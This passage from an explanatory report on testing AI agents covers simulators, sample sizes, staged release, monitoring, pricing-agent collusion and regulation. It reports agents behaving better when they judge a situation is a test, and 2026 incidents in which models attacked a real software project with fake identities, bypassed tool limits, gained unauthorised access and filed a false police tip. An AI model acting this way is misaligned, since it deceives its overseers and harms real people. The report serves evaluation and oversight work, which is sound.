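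Describing the shopper to the model doesn't easily fix this. When Cherep and colleagues told the agents that the user was on a tight budget, the agents chose mainly on price and ignored most other features. Real customers on a budget presumably still care a little about quality. But if customers send shopping agents to the store, then shopping agents are the right counterparts for the test.

Models' choices match people's no better in crisis games. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and options as groups of students in four simulations. The models picked the students' option in 25% to 54% of first-round decisions and 16% to 33% of second-round ones. Each decision had three to six options, so random picking would match the students 17% to 33% of the time, about as often as the models did in the second round. But the study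 doesn't report how often a second group of students would have agreed with the first, and that rate might also be low.

It makes sense to use simulated people to search for failures and real people to check the results. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of 1,000 tasks with simulated customers. Testers repeat 100 of those tasks with real customers, and the agent succeeds in 70 of them, compared with 80 when the customers were simulated. A better estimate of its success rate with real customers across all 1,000 tasks is then about 70%, with a margin of error that depends mostly on the 100 repeated tasks.

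### Cost, consent and sample size

Experiments with people are often small. For *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 unpaid volunteers used one of four approval screens and made 12 decisions each. That is 960 decisions, but a cautious person tends to be cautious all 12 times. If the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.2, which is an assumption, the 960 are worth only

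960 / (1 + 11 × 0.2) = 300

independent decisions, or 75 per screen. Near an approval rate of 50%, the difference between two screens would then be uncertain by about 16 percentage points either way.

Suppose testers want to know whether a new screen reduces approval of harmful actions from 40% to 30%. They need about 350 independent decisions per screen to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop. With 12 decisions per person and the same correlation, that means about 94 people for each screen, or 188 in all. Volunteers from the public, at $20 each, would cost $3,760. Grid operators at $200 each would cost ten times as much, and a power company may not have 188 available. Testers can use the volunteers to choose between screens and save the operators for the final test, as long as they check that the two groups make similar mistakes.

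Participants should agree to take part before the test begins, as the 80 volunteers did. This is awkward in supervision tests, because participants who know where the planted errors are can't be surprised by them. The testers can say beforehand that some of the agent's actions may be wrong, and explain the details afterwards. People who never joined the test are harder to protect. The agent's public post named six researchers without their consent, even though they worked in the laboratory running the experiment. Confining an agent's messages to people who have consented would prevent this, but would make the test somewhat less realistic.

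Most of these experiments are also short, while trust in a machine can build up over months. In *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025) call for long-running studies, including randomised trials, of how extended contact with agents affects people. To test a supervisor this way, researchers could plant one harmful action a month in an agent's otherwise normal work, block it from taking effect, and record whether the supervisor still catches the one planted in the sixth month.

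## Do test results still hold after deployment?

An agent's test results may not hold after deployment. The simulation may have been wrong from the start, rivals may have replaced their agents since the test, or the agent may have behaved well only because it recognised the test. A supervisor's test results can also go out of date, since someone who catches every planted error in the first month may miss one in the sixth.

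### Calibrating the simulation

To calibrate a simulator, testers adjust its numbers until it reproduces real data. For the simulated coffee town, they could collect several years of prices and sales and look for the demand formula that fits best. The earlier example used

q = 1,000 − 875(p − 5) + 750(r − 5),

where p is a shop's own price and r is the average price at the others. Suppose shoppers are actually less willing to switch shops, and the true formula is

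q = 1,000 − 500(p − 5) + 375(r − 5).

The two formulas predict identical sales whenever all the shops charge the same price, so past data cannot distinguish the formulas if the shops have always moved their prices together. But the competitive price is $4.25 under the first formula and $5.00 under the second, so an agent that charges $5.00 would fail the test in a simulation that uses the first formula and pass in one that uses the second.

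The chain could test which formula is right by cutting its price by 10 cents in randomly chosen weeks. As long as its rivals don't react at once, each shop should sell about 88 more jars if the first formula is right and 50 more if the second is.

Testers then need to check the simulator against data they didn't use to calibrate it. They might calibrate it on one year's records and use it to predict the next year's average price in 50 towns. For each town, the simulator would give a range that should contain the true price 90% of the time. If only 31 of the 50 prices fall within their ranges, the simulator is much less accurate than its ranges imply. The simulator should also reproduce patterns that testers didn't fit it to, such as how long price wars last.

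Even a simulator that passes these checks may be wrong about how rivals will react to a new agent, because the records predate that agent. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* lists other gaps that past data may not reveal, warning that short tests can miss behaviour that emerges as agents adapt to each other and that clean inputs can hide problems with messy ones. An agent with three tools in the simulation may also choose badly when it has thirty.

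Researchers disagree about which way these simplifications bias the pricing experiments. Critics say that real markets have uncertain demand, differing costs and changing competitors, which make collusion harder. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* replies that real markets also have predictable seasons and stable sets of competitors, which make collusion easier. Both arguments are plausible, and the balance probably varies by market. Keppo and colleagues found that language-model agents colluded less when one agent couldn't see its rival's past prices, so a simulation that shows every price to every seller could exaggerate collusion in a market where prices are private.

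### How results expire

A result can expire even if the agent stays exactly the same. Suppose the pricing agent overcharges shoppers in 0.2% of simulated towns with ordinary rivals, but in 10% of towns where the main rival runs the same agent. If 5% of the chain's towns have such a rival, the overall failure rate is

0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.69%.

If that share grows to 40%, the failure rate rises to 4.12%. Testers can update the figure without rerunning the test if they recorded a separate failure rate for each kind of rival.

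They have no failure rate for a kind of rival they never tested. The most cautious assumption is that the agent always fails against it. If f is the highest plausible failure rate against the tested rivals, and u is the share of towns with an untested one, the overall rate could be as high as

(1 − u) × f + u.

If f is 1%, a chain that tolerates a 3% failure rate has to retest once u passes about 2%. If rivals in another 1% of towns switch to untested agents every month, the test result holds for about two months. This limit is strict, since a new agent probably behaves somewhat like an old one, but the chain would need evidence of that similarity before relying on the result for longer.

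The chain often won't know what software its rivals use, so it needs several triggers for a retest:

- a change to its own agent's model, instructions, tools or limits
- signs of untested rivals in more than 2% of towns
- a cost, price or reaction time outside the range in the test
- a serious failure elsewhere involving an agent built on the same model
- a fixed date, in case it missed the other signs.

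Agents that keep learning are harder to deal with because they gradually become different from the agents that were tested. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) notes that such learning complicates the usual ways of validating financial software, and warns that connections between firms' agents could lead to correlated behaviour. A firm can freeze the learning between tests, but the agent then adapts more slowly. Freezing the model isn't enough if the agent also keeps notes. In Vaid's experiments, reading a few lines in a shared file changed how often agents cheated. After six months, an agent's own notes may contain material that the tests didn't include.

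### When the agent recognises the test

In 2015, Volkswagen admitted selling diesel cars whose software detected the official emissions test and fully controlled pollution only while the test was running. *Collusion Risks* raises the possibility that a pricing agent could similarly price competitively during certification and collude after release. Investigators could look for the code that Volkswagen's engineers had deliberately written. A language model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, which would leave investigators no such code to find.

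Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In one experiment, Anthropic had its model Claude decide, before acting, whether its situation was real or a test. Claude behaved better after calling the situation a test than after calling it real. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, because the researchers didn't assign the belief at random. Scenarios that looked real may have been more tempting in other ways.

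The pricing evidence is less direct because none of Riemer and colleagues' DeepSeek agents was told it was in a test, though telling agents they are being watched may have a similar effect. When the agents were told that someone would monitor both their behaviour and their thoughts, the average price fell from $1.669 to $1.566, though the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly. Telling them only that someone would monitor their thoughts left Δ, the measure of collusion, at 0.44. When the instructions also hinted at collusion, the same warning led to significantly more collusion, with no noticeable change in another model's ratings of how collusive the written reasoning was.

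Believing that a situation is a test can also make an agent behave worse. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) investigated a July 2026 incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a security test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

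Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from evaluation awareness, meaning the models recognized they were being tested. A company deciding whether to release a newer model would need to know which, because an improvement due to evaluation awareness could disappear after release.

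Evaluation awareness also weakens the evidence from a clean result. Suppose the pricing agent completes 300 runs without a failure but recognises the test in 240 of them. Only the other 60 show how it behaves when it takes the market to be real, so the upper limit on its failure rate in real use rises from about 1% to about 5%. Even 5% may be too low, because the agent may have recognised the test in some of those 60 runs without writing that it had.

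### Remedies for evaluation awareness

Testers can make the simulation harder to recognise by giving the agent real product names, realistic delays and the occasional broken data feed. They can then ask the model to sort test records from real ones and see whether it does better than chance. Even in a realistic test, an agent may have other reasons to behave well. AISI found no research sabotage in tests of three Anthropic models, but noted that a sophisticated model might attempt it only when confident of success. Similarly, a pricing agent might not raise prices until it has seen its rivals follow price changes several times, and a short test would end before then.

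Riemer and colleagues suggest using a probe, a small program trained to read the model's internal activity, to estimate whether the model represents the situation as a test. The testers would then alter that activity to push the model towards treating the situation as real. They need access to the model's internals, which a supermarket buying an agent usually won't have. To train the probe, they also need reliable examples of tests that the model recognised as tests and tests that it didn't.

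Altering the activity also means testing a slightly different agent from the one the company will release, so the method is more useful as a check than as the test itself. If the alteration raises the agent's coffee price from $4.25 to $5.40, its original pass is suspect. An unchanged price is only mildly reassuring, because the probe may have missed whatever the agent was reacting to.

A pricing agent's developer can check whether a test result holds by comparing the agent's behavior in the simulation with its behavior in a pilot. The comparison should use pilot weeks when costs and rivals' prices closely matched those in the simulation. If the agent raised its price in 5% of such weeks in the simulation and 20% in the pilot, the test result doesn't carry over, whatever the reason.

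Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes in its reasoning that the situation is simulated. Otherwise evaluators could excuse almost any failure, and they would disregard the harm a model might cause by mistaking a real situation for a simulated one.

### Realistic tests that reached real people

Connecting a test to the real world is the easiest way to make it realistic, but the agent can then affect people who never agreed to take part. This happened several times in 2026.

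AISI's July tests asked agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the test in 10 of 122 runs, taking 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

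In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The behaviour had begun on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July because of unusual network traffic. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no real-world harm, but said that in several cases people's vigilance had narrowly prevented it.

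Agents in separate runs also influenced one another, so AISI had accidentally run an interaction test. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. Mythos 5's 9 failures in 43 runs (21%) therefore weren't all independent, which makes the results harder to interpret.

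Anthropic found similar problems in its own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during a contractor's security tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, but because of a setup error they did. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records. The fourth dated from January but was found only in August, because the first search had missed a set of records.

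On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed less serious cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude had submitted a sensitive form, exploited a basic software flaw, and worked around access restrictions, including limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic said the cases it found had minimal real-world impact, and that it had notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

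In a separate case on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026). The Philadelphia police learned of the tip from Anthropic almost 12 weeks later.

Both organisations changed their tests. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. AISI no longer allows it by default, and says staff must now justify each exception. It is also adding monitoring that can block actions during a test, as well as checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way, because some of the July instructions wrongly implied that this was impossible.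 AISI's decision to allow open internet access had become outdated, much as a test result can. It acknowledged that it had accepted the risk with earlier models and hadn't reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

In a closed test, testers can't see how an agent would deal with a real website's broken form or a stranger's reply if they have replaced both with copies, and an imperfect copy may let the agent recognize that it is being tested. Pricing agents are easier to contain, because testers can calculate sales and rivals' prices without putting any new price in a shop. If an agent has to read the web, testers could let it view selected live pages but block it from sending anything. They would have to enforce these limits on the network itself, since Claude found ways around the limits in its fetching tool.

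### Releasing the agent in stages

A company can also learn from real use by releasing an agent to a few users or places and expanding only if nothing goes wrong. AI companies already release models this way. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have released models to selected partners first and slowed or paused some releases.

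This works well for harms that appear early, at a small scale, and that the company can measure. Suppose the supermarket chain introduces its pricing agent in ten randomly chosen towns and compares them with ten others. If coffee prices typically differ between towns by about 15 cents (the standard deviation), the difference between the two groups' averages has a standard error of

15 × √(1/10 + 1/10) = 6.7 cents.

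The chain would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 19-cent price rise. It would almost certainly detect the 40-cent rise in the earlier example, but could easily miss a 10-cent rise. The comparison doesn't need a competitive benchmark, which is an advantage outside a simulation. If rivals will use agents later, the comparison depends on some of the rivals in the ten towns already using them.

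Other harms appear only at full scale. A pilot with 1,000 of the 100,000 home batteries in the earlier example would add only 5 megawatts of demand in the cheapest hour, which a grid operator might not notice. Expanding in smaller steps helps if the harm grows gradually. If the system suddenly becomes unstable at a certain size, as the voltage controllers did, even the last safe stage may show little sign of the problem.

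### Monitoring after release

The harm that occurs before somebody stops an agent is roughly

harm per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to stop it).

Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10 million a minute. If its staff had stopped the program after half an hour, the firm would still have lost about $300 million. An automatic check that acted within a minute could have prevented almost all of the loss.

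Pricing agents cause harm more slowly. In the earlier example, two shops each sell 950 jars a week at $5.40 instead of $5.00, which costs shoppers an extra $760 a week. If the chain reviews prices every 13 weeks, shoppers in one town pay an extra $9,880 before anybody looks. Across 500 such towns, that is $4.9 million. The chain has little reason to look, because its profit has gone up.

*Collusion Risks* argues against relying on monitoring because monitoring requires a visible violation, and agents can raise prices without leaving evidence of an agreement. This is a good argument against waiting for proof of intent, but a less convincing one against monitoring prices, which a regulator can see even when nobody can say who was to blame. The regulator would still need comparison towns or something similar to tell collusion from a rise in costs.

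Monitoring can prevent harm if it checks actions before they take effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A similar check could stop an agent from submitting a form to the police. It could not easily stop two agents from settling on high prices, because each price change looks acceptable by itself.

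False alarms limit how strict such a check can be. When Anthropic later searched about 481 million records for signs of internet access, its first scan flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. A second scan of those found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That rate is fine for a search of old records that another program will check. But if a live monitor stopped an agent that often, about once every 52 tasks, staff might start approving its alerts without reading them.

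### Trading halts and hard limits

A trading halt pauses a market when prices move too far or too fast, which gives people time to check for errors and place new orders. In the 2010 flash crash, a brief pause came before the recovery, but only after 13 minutes of selling. A halt doesn't help people who have already sold at the bottom, and traders who expect one may rush to sell before it starts. Halts also don't help with slow harms, such as informed traders holding back, because prices never move sharply enough to trigger a halt.

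A hard limit enforced outside the agent, such as the earlier cap on refunds, acts immediately. It doesn't depend on knowing why the agent failed, so it also protects against failures that testers never imagined. A cap on the total number of shares Knight could buy or sell would have worked whether the cause was old code, a bad model or an attacker. However, a limit doesn't prevent harm within it, such as a coffee price of $5.40 under a cap of $5.50.

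| Harm | Release in stages | Monitoring | Trading halt | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty program floods an exchange with orders | Only if an early stage uses the faulty part | Only if somebody or something acts within minutes | Partly, if prices move sharply | Yes, if it caps total orders |
| Many firms' agents sell at once | Unlikely, with few agents in early stages | Usually too late | Yes, but after prices have fallen | Only if the firms' limits add up to a safe total |
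| Two shops' agents slowly raise prices | Yes, with comparison towns and rivals that use agents | After weeks or months | No | Only above the price cap |
| An agent sends the police a false tip | Possibly, with fewer people affected | Yes, if it blocks the action first | No | Yes, if the agent can't submit forms |

Simultaneous selling by many firms is the hardest of these to catch in time. If 20 funds may each sell up to 4,000 futures contracts, together they can sell 80,000 without any fund exceeding its limit. That is more than the order that preceded the flash crash. No single fund's pilot or monitoring would reveal this. A simulation can put all 20 agents in one market before release, but the result will depend on how well the testers guess who will be willing to buy.

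## Should interaction testing be required, and who would carry it out?

Someone would have to test the 20 funds' agents together in one market, and no single fund has the power or much reason to do it. Rival supermarkets have even less reason to test theirs, since a chain whose agent keeps coffee at $5.40 earns more than it would if the chains competed on price. The case for compulsory testing is strongest where the company that would have to pay for the test profits from the harm the test could reveal.

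### Why behaviour might be the only evidence

Competition law in the world's largest economies punishes firms that agree to keep prices high, but mostly leaves them alone if prices stay high without an agreement. Investigators therefore look for emails, meetings or somebody who admits to a deal. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that this search will fail when reasoning agents set prices, and that firms should need a certificate before using one.

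Two DeepSeek agents told only to maximise profit scored 0.44 on the collusion measure Δ. When the instructions also hinted at collusive practices, Δ was 0.32, and when they openly told the agents to collude, it was 0.61. A court comparing the first two sets of instructions would have suspected the firm that hinted at collusion, although its agents colluded no more than those told only to maximise profit.

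The agents' written reasoning was no better as evidence, because the models that judged it couldn't tell collusive agents from competitive ones, so only the agents' behaviour is left to examine. Riemer and colleagues draw on the economist Joseph Harrington, who in 2018 divided the possible remedies into reading the algorithm and simulating its behaviour. They think their results rule out reading the algorithm. They would also reverse the burden of proof, so that using such an agent counts in law as a sign of intent to collude unless the firm can show that it prices competitively.

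The case is weaker for instructions than for reasoning. When told to minimise the price, the same DeepSeek agents charged $1.32 on average, below the competitive price of $1.47. GPT-5.4 stopped colluding when told to. Instructions affect prices, but a firm can't tell how without testing them.

Presuming intent is the hardest step to justify, because models differ so much. A government can require a test without presuming guilt, as aviation regulators do with collision-avoidance systems. The better argument for testing before release is that testers know the competitive price in a simulation but not in a real market.

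### Four objections to certification

Critics object that the experiments are artificial and doubt that collusion in a simulated market would carry over to a real one. Riemer and colleagues reply that this criticism would apply to any simulation. They add that nobody can measure collusion directly in a real market, because demand there is unknown, so taking the criticism seriously would mean giving up on oversight altogether.

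That reply goes too far. Economists found higher margins at German petrol stations without knowing the exact demand for petrol, and Reid and colleagues put the rise at about 36% where two or three stations competed. The certification paper's own results also support the objection, since collusion fell sharply when a third seller joined. The objection is a good reason to doubt that every pricing agent needs a certificate, but it does little to justify skipping the test in a town with two supermarkets.

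A petrol station owner may lawfully check the price across the road every morning and match it. Critics say that forbidding software to do this would hold machines to a stricter standard than people and could distort competition. Riemer and colleagues answer that the law tolerates such conduct only because people find it hard to sustain and investigators find it hard to prove. Because agents can sustain it more easily, Riemer and colleagues call equal treatment "regulatory abdication, not neutrality".

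This answer is reasonable, and there is another argument for it. A court can't sensibly order a shopkeeper to ignore a nearby competitor's prices, but a regulator can require a chain to use an agent that has been shown to undercut high prices. However, this argument applies to pricing software in general. A rule that covered only reasoning agents would miss the German stations, which didn't use language models, and the Q-learning programs, which had no written reasoning.

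One argument against requiring interaction testing is that present law is enough. Courts can infer collusion from a market's structure or from suspicious price patterns. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reports that regulators of wholesale electricity markets already scan bids for signs such as unusually similar prices and coordinated withholding of capacity. The counterargument is that prices can be high for innocent reasons, such as overloaded power lines, so regulators who rely on prices alone will either miss collusion or punish firms that did nothing wrong.

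Silent collusion also deprives investigators of confessions, one of their best tools. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for a long-running cartel. Idowu and colleagues note that one member, MAN, escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel. If two shops' agents raise prices without messaging each other or being instructed to, nobody at either company has anything to confess.

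Present law therefore looks inadequate for this kind of collusion. Instead of certifying every agent, a regulator could look for towns with suspicious prices and then test the agents used there in a simulation. Firms would have to keep a working copy of each agent, with its instructions and notes, so that the regulator could test the version that set the prices. This would cost much less than testing every agent, but shoppers would pay the high prices until the regulator noticed them.

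Developers could correct the problem themselves by adding randomness to agents' decisions or training rival agents separately. Market pressure might also correct it, if customers reject suppliers whose agents raise prices. Riemer and colleagues are right to doubt this, because the supplier's customer is the shop, which gains from high prices, and shoppers have no say in which agent it chooses.

They are too pessimistic about the technical half. Bichler and colleagues lowered prices by changing what the agents could see. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Chica and colleagues in which Q-learning programs set prices for rival platforms. Chica's team added a penalty to the learning rule for charging more than the market average. As they raised the penalty, collusion fell almost to zero.

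Few companies would choose to train an agent this way, since the purpose is to reduce its profit. The DeepSeek agents also barely responded to fines, so a remedy that works on one kind of agent may fail on another. A regulator who wants companies to use these remedies still needs a test of whether they work.

### When the cost is worth it

In November 2025, UK Finance (2025), which represents British banks, argued against adding regulation or guidance prematurely. It wants supervision of agents to be proportionate, based on risk and aimed at specific points of uncertainty. Banks have an obvious interest in lighter rules, but proportion matters here, and the coffee example can show how much.

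A thorough test of the pricing agent cost $75,000. When two shops in a town both charged $5.40, shoppers there paid an extra $760 a week. Suppose an untested agent has a 10% chance of causing this, and that a test would always catch it. The test would then save shoppers an expected $76 a week per town. For a chain in 500 towns, that is $38,000 a week, so shoppers' savings would cover the cost of the test in about two weeks, compared with about 19 years for a grocer with one shop.

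A size threshold would therefore make sense, but it should count all the shops that use the same agent. If 500 independent grocers buy one supplier's agent, they can raise prices in as many towns as the chain. The supplier could test the agent once for all of them, as long as the grocers don't change its instructions.

### No single firm controls the counterparts

A company ordered to test its agent against its rivals' agents may be unable to get access to them. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share.

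| Governance tier | Example | Who can bring the agents together | Practical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | A coding tool and its worker agents | The company that owns them | The whole system in a sandbox |
| Federated | Sellers' pricing agents on one online marketplace | The marketplace, or the sellers by agreement | A joint test in a shared environment |
| Open | A purchasing agent dealing with strangers online | Nobody | Simulated counterparts, including hostile ones |

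In the first tier, the owner can start with a few agents and a small set of permitted actions, then make the sandbox more realistic as it learns how the agents behave. This can be expensive, but no outsider has to cooperate.

For the federated tier, Reid and colleagues suggest mandatory joint testing. Every organisation that joins the shared system would agree to enter its agent in a shared test environment, a closed copy of the system instrumented to record what happens, and organisations would share the results. If no such environment exists, or a company doesn't yet know who the other members will be, the company can test against simulated counterparties instead. These might be copies of its own agent or agents it builds to resemble those of likely rivals, so the test's value depends on how accurately the company guesses what the other agents will be like.

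"Mandatory" here means required by the members' agreement. The Gradient Institute's framework sets out possible controls and who could apply them, but makes no recommendations about legislation. It explains that voluntary controls on collusion would fail because a seller that adopts them gives up profit while its rivals keep colluding. The shared agreement therefore has to bind everyone.

An online marketplace could require interaction testing. Reid and colleagues report that major retailers already use agents that change prices many times a day in response to competitors' live prices on Amazon. Amazon could make a joint test of such agents a condition of selling there. Reid and colleagues compare federated governance to an international flight, which passes between two countries' regulators and air traffic controllers under common rules. However, they say that creating a standing arena where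 different organisations can register their agents and test them together over long periods is an open problem.

The two supermarkets in the coffee example don't fit this tier, even though they are ordinary companies in a regulated market. They have no contract with each other and no marketplace operator above them, and their agents interact only through shelf prices. Only a public authority with the necessary legal power could require both chains to take part in a joint test.

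For agents in the open tier, even a public authority couldn't assemble their counterparts for testing, because nobody knows who those counterparts will be. Reid and colleagues advise companies to treat every unknown counterpart as potentially hostile and test their own agent against capable attackers. A single successful attack is enough to prove a weakness, but a stranger's agent may still have abilities it has reason to hide, however many attacks fail.

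### Could a joint test break competition law?

Testing rivals' pricing agents together could itself help them collude. In the coffee example, a shop earns $2,000 a week at $5.00. If it raises its price to $5.40, it earns $2,280 if its rival follows and $1,680 if the rival stays at $5.00. If p is the probability that the rival follows, the rise pays only when

1,680 + 600p > 2,000, or p > 53%.

A manager who thinks there is a 40% chance that the rival will follow a price rise won't raise the price. If a joint test then shows that the rival's agent nearly always follows, the manager will expect a rise to earn almost $280 a week more, without having asked the rival anything.

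Competition authorities worry about this kind of information. Idowu and colleagues describe a case in which container shipping companies publicly announced price rises they weren't committed to. The European Commission didn't fine them, but had them stop publishing these intentions so that each would be less certain of the others' plans. In 2025 it fined the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo a combined €329 million for conduct that included exchanging commercially sensitive information. The way a rival's agent will respond to a price rise is arguably more sensitive than an announcement, because it predicts what the rival will do.

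Rivals can still work together on a common problem. In 2025, the bank messaging network Swift ran a trial in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data, as Reid and colleagues report. A joint pricing test would carry less legal risk if it separated the firms in a similar way:

- An independent tester runs each firm's agent as a sealed program that the other firms can't inspect.
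- Each firm gets results only for its own agent, averaged over several rivals.
- The tester erases anything the agents learned about one another.
- Firms can't keep adjusting their agents and entering them again until profits rise.

The averaging matters because even a simple "fail" can reveal how a rival's agent behaved. If only two chains take part and one fails because prices rose too high, it can infer that the other's agent raised prices too. With two firms, it would be safer for the tester to base the official result on simulated rivals and give the joint test results only to the regulator.

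These precautions reduce the risk but don't settle the legal question, which would depend on the country and on what the firms learned. Companies would probably want written guidance from the competition authority first. Reid and colleagues see a similar problem in emergencies, when operators of different platforms may lack the legal protection to halt a spreading failure together.

### What the rules ask for now

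**The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA)**, which regulates financial firms and markets, asks firms to understand and control their agents but doesn't require interaction tests. It published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) in November for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026) explains in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an agent even if another company supplied it. They must be able to show how much autonomy the agent has, what risks it creates and how they would control those risks in real time and under stress.

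Under the FCA's guidance, firms should prepare for customers who use their own AI agents, and work out how to recognise an agent, what it may do and whether to accept a payment it orders. A bank could hardly prepare for this without testing its systems with some customers' agents. But the FCA leaves the method to the bank, so a bank might think a careful policy was enough without any testing.

The FCA has said it plans no extra regulations for AI and will rely on existing ones, such as the duty to avoid causing consumers foreseeable harm. Opinion may be shifting. PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* reported that British regulators were calling for tougher rules as agents enter banking. For now the FCA helps firms with testing. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) describes a sandbox for firms that are still experimenting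 and a live-testing scheme for those ready to release a product. The FCA expects live testing to help it and firms reach a shared understanding of how to validate models and make them robust. Albu reports that the FCA also plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms, policymakers and technology providers.

**The EU's AI Act** requires general tests that could include interaction. The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Before release, the provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors arising from its interaction with people or other systems. A provider could meet that duty by testing the system in a simulated grid with other controllers, but the Act doesn't require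 those controllers to react to what the system does.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. They would cover an agent that controls voltage but not one that prices coffee, and probably not one that only bids in an electricity market. The EU's separate rules for trading algorithms require tests, though not against other firms' algorithms.

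California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, requires no tests. It restricts pricing software that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data, and it makes lawsuits over collusion easier to start. Riemer and colleagues welcome the protection it gives to plaintiffs who have no direct evidence of a conspiracy, but think it doesn't go far enough. Two chains that bought the same agent might have to worry about this law, but they would have less reason to if they used different agents that simply tracked each other's prices.

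A law enforced through lawsuits can also discourage testing. If a chain tests its agent and finds that prices rise, plaintiffs could use the result against it, a risk the chain would not face if it never tested. Compulsory testing would remove that reason to avoid testing. A legislature that preferred voluntary tests could instead limit how plaintiffs may use the results when a firm promptly corrected the problem.

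US federal authorities have so far challenged pricing software in court. The Department of Justice sued RealPage, which makes software that recommends apartment rents, over its use of landlords' unpublished data. Riemer and colleagues recount that the Federal Trade Commission has accused Amazon of using algorithms to get competitors to raise prices. Both cases concern conduct after release, and neither creates a duty to test an agent beforehand.

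### Calls for neutral testing grounds

SIPRI's researchers want governments and companies to set up secure, neutral sandboxes where models from different providers can interact. They suggest that the International Telecommunication Union (a United Nations agency), the international network of government AI safety institutes, and industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum could coordinate the work. They also want a "social contract" for agents, meaning agreed norms for how agents should behave toward one another.

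A sandbox of this kind would fill the gap that the researchers identified, since a laboratory can't easily test its model with a competitor's. It would be less useful for the supermarkets, because four models might behave well together with the sandbox's instructions and still raise prices with the chains' own instructions and data feeds. Neutral sandboxes would be best at finding weaknesses that many companies' agents share. Each company could then check its own agents for those weaknesses.

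The scientists, AI developers and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 were more cautious. They set out priorities for research and good practice but didn't propose a legal duty to test. They made adversarial testing of several agents together a research priority, and included the stability of groups of agents among ten principles for managing agents' risks. But they judged that methods for groups were less mature than, for example, those for restricting an agent's permissions. They also concluded that no developer, user or cloud provider could make agents safe alone.

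The methods are immature, which is a serious argument against a broad certificate because companies would spend money on tests that might not predict anything. The argument is weaker against narrow requirements where testers already know what to measure. They can calculate the competitive price in a simulated market and check whether voltage swings die away in a simulated grid. No comparable measure exists yet for an agent that negotiates by email.

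Reid and colleagues point to another drawback of requiring sign-off too early. Risk assessors are used to approving a list of specified activities, and an agent with a broad job has no such list. Many agents therefore never get past the experimental stage, or companies restrict them to narrow procedures. This may be good for an agent that controls a power line, but it would be wasteful for one that organises meetings.

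### Who should run the tests?

The choice of tester affects what the test can find, because no candidate combines full access with independence.

| Tester | Access | Cost | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the agent or model | The model's internals, but often not the customer's instructions, data or rivals | Low per customer, since one test can serve many | Low, because it wants to sell the agent |
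| Deployer, such as the supermarket | The exact agent and its working environment, but not rivals' agents | High if every firm builds its own simulation | Low, and lowest where it profits from the harm |
| Exchange, marketplace or grid operator | Data on the whole system, and every member's agent if its rules demand them | Moderate, and members can share it | Mixed, because it may have its own stake |
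| Public institute or regulator | Whatever the law or voluntary agreements provide | High to set up, then spread across an industry | High, if the firms it tests don't control its budget |

Developers are best placed to look for faults that every copy of an agent shares. They can also check a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. But a developer that sells to both chains has a conflict of interest, because both customers would prefer higher prices.

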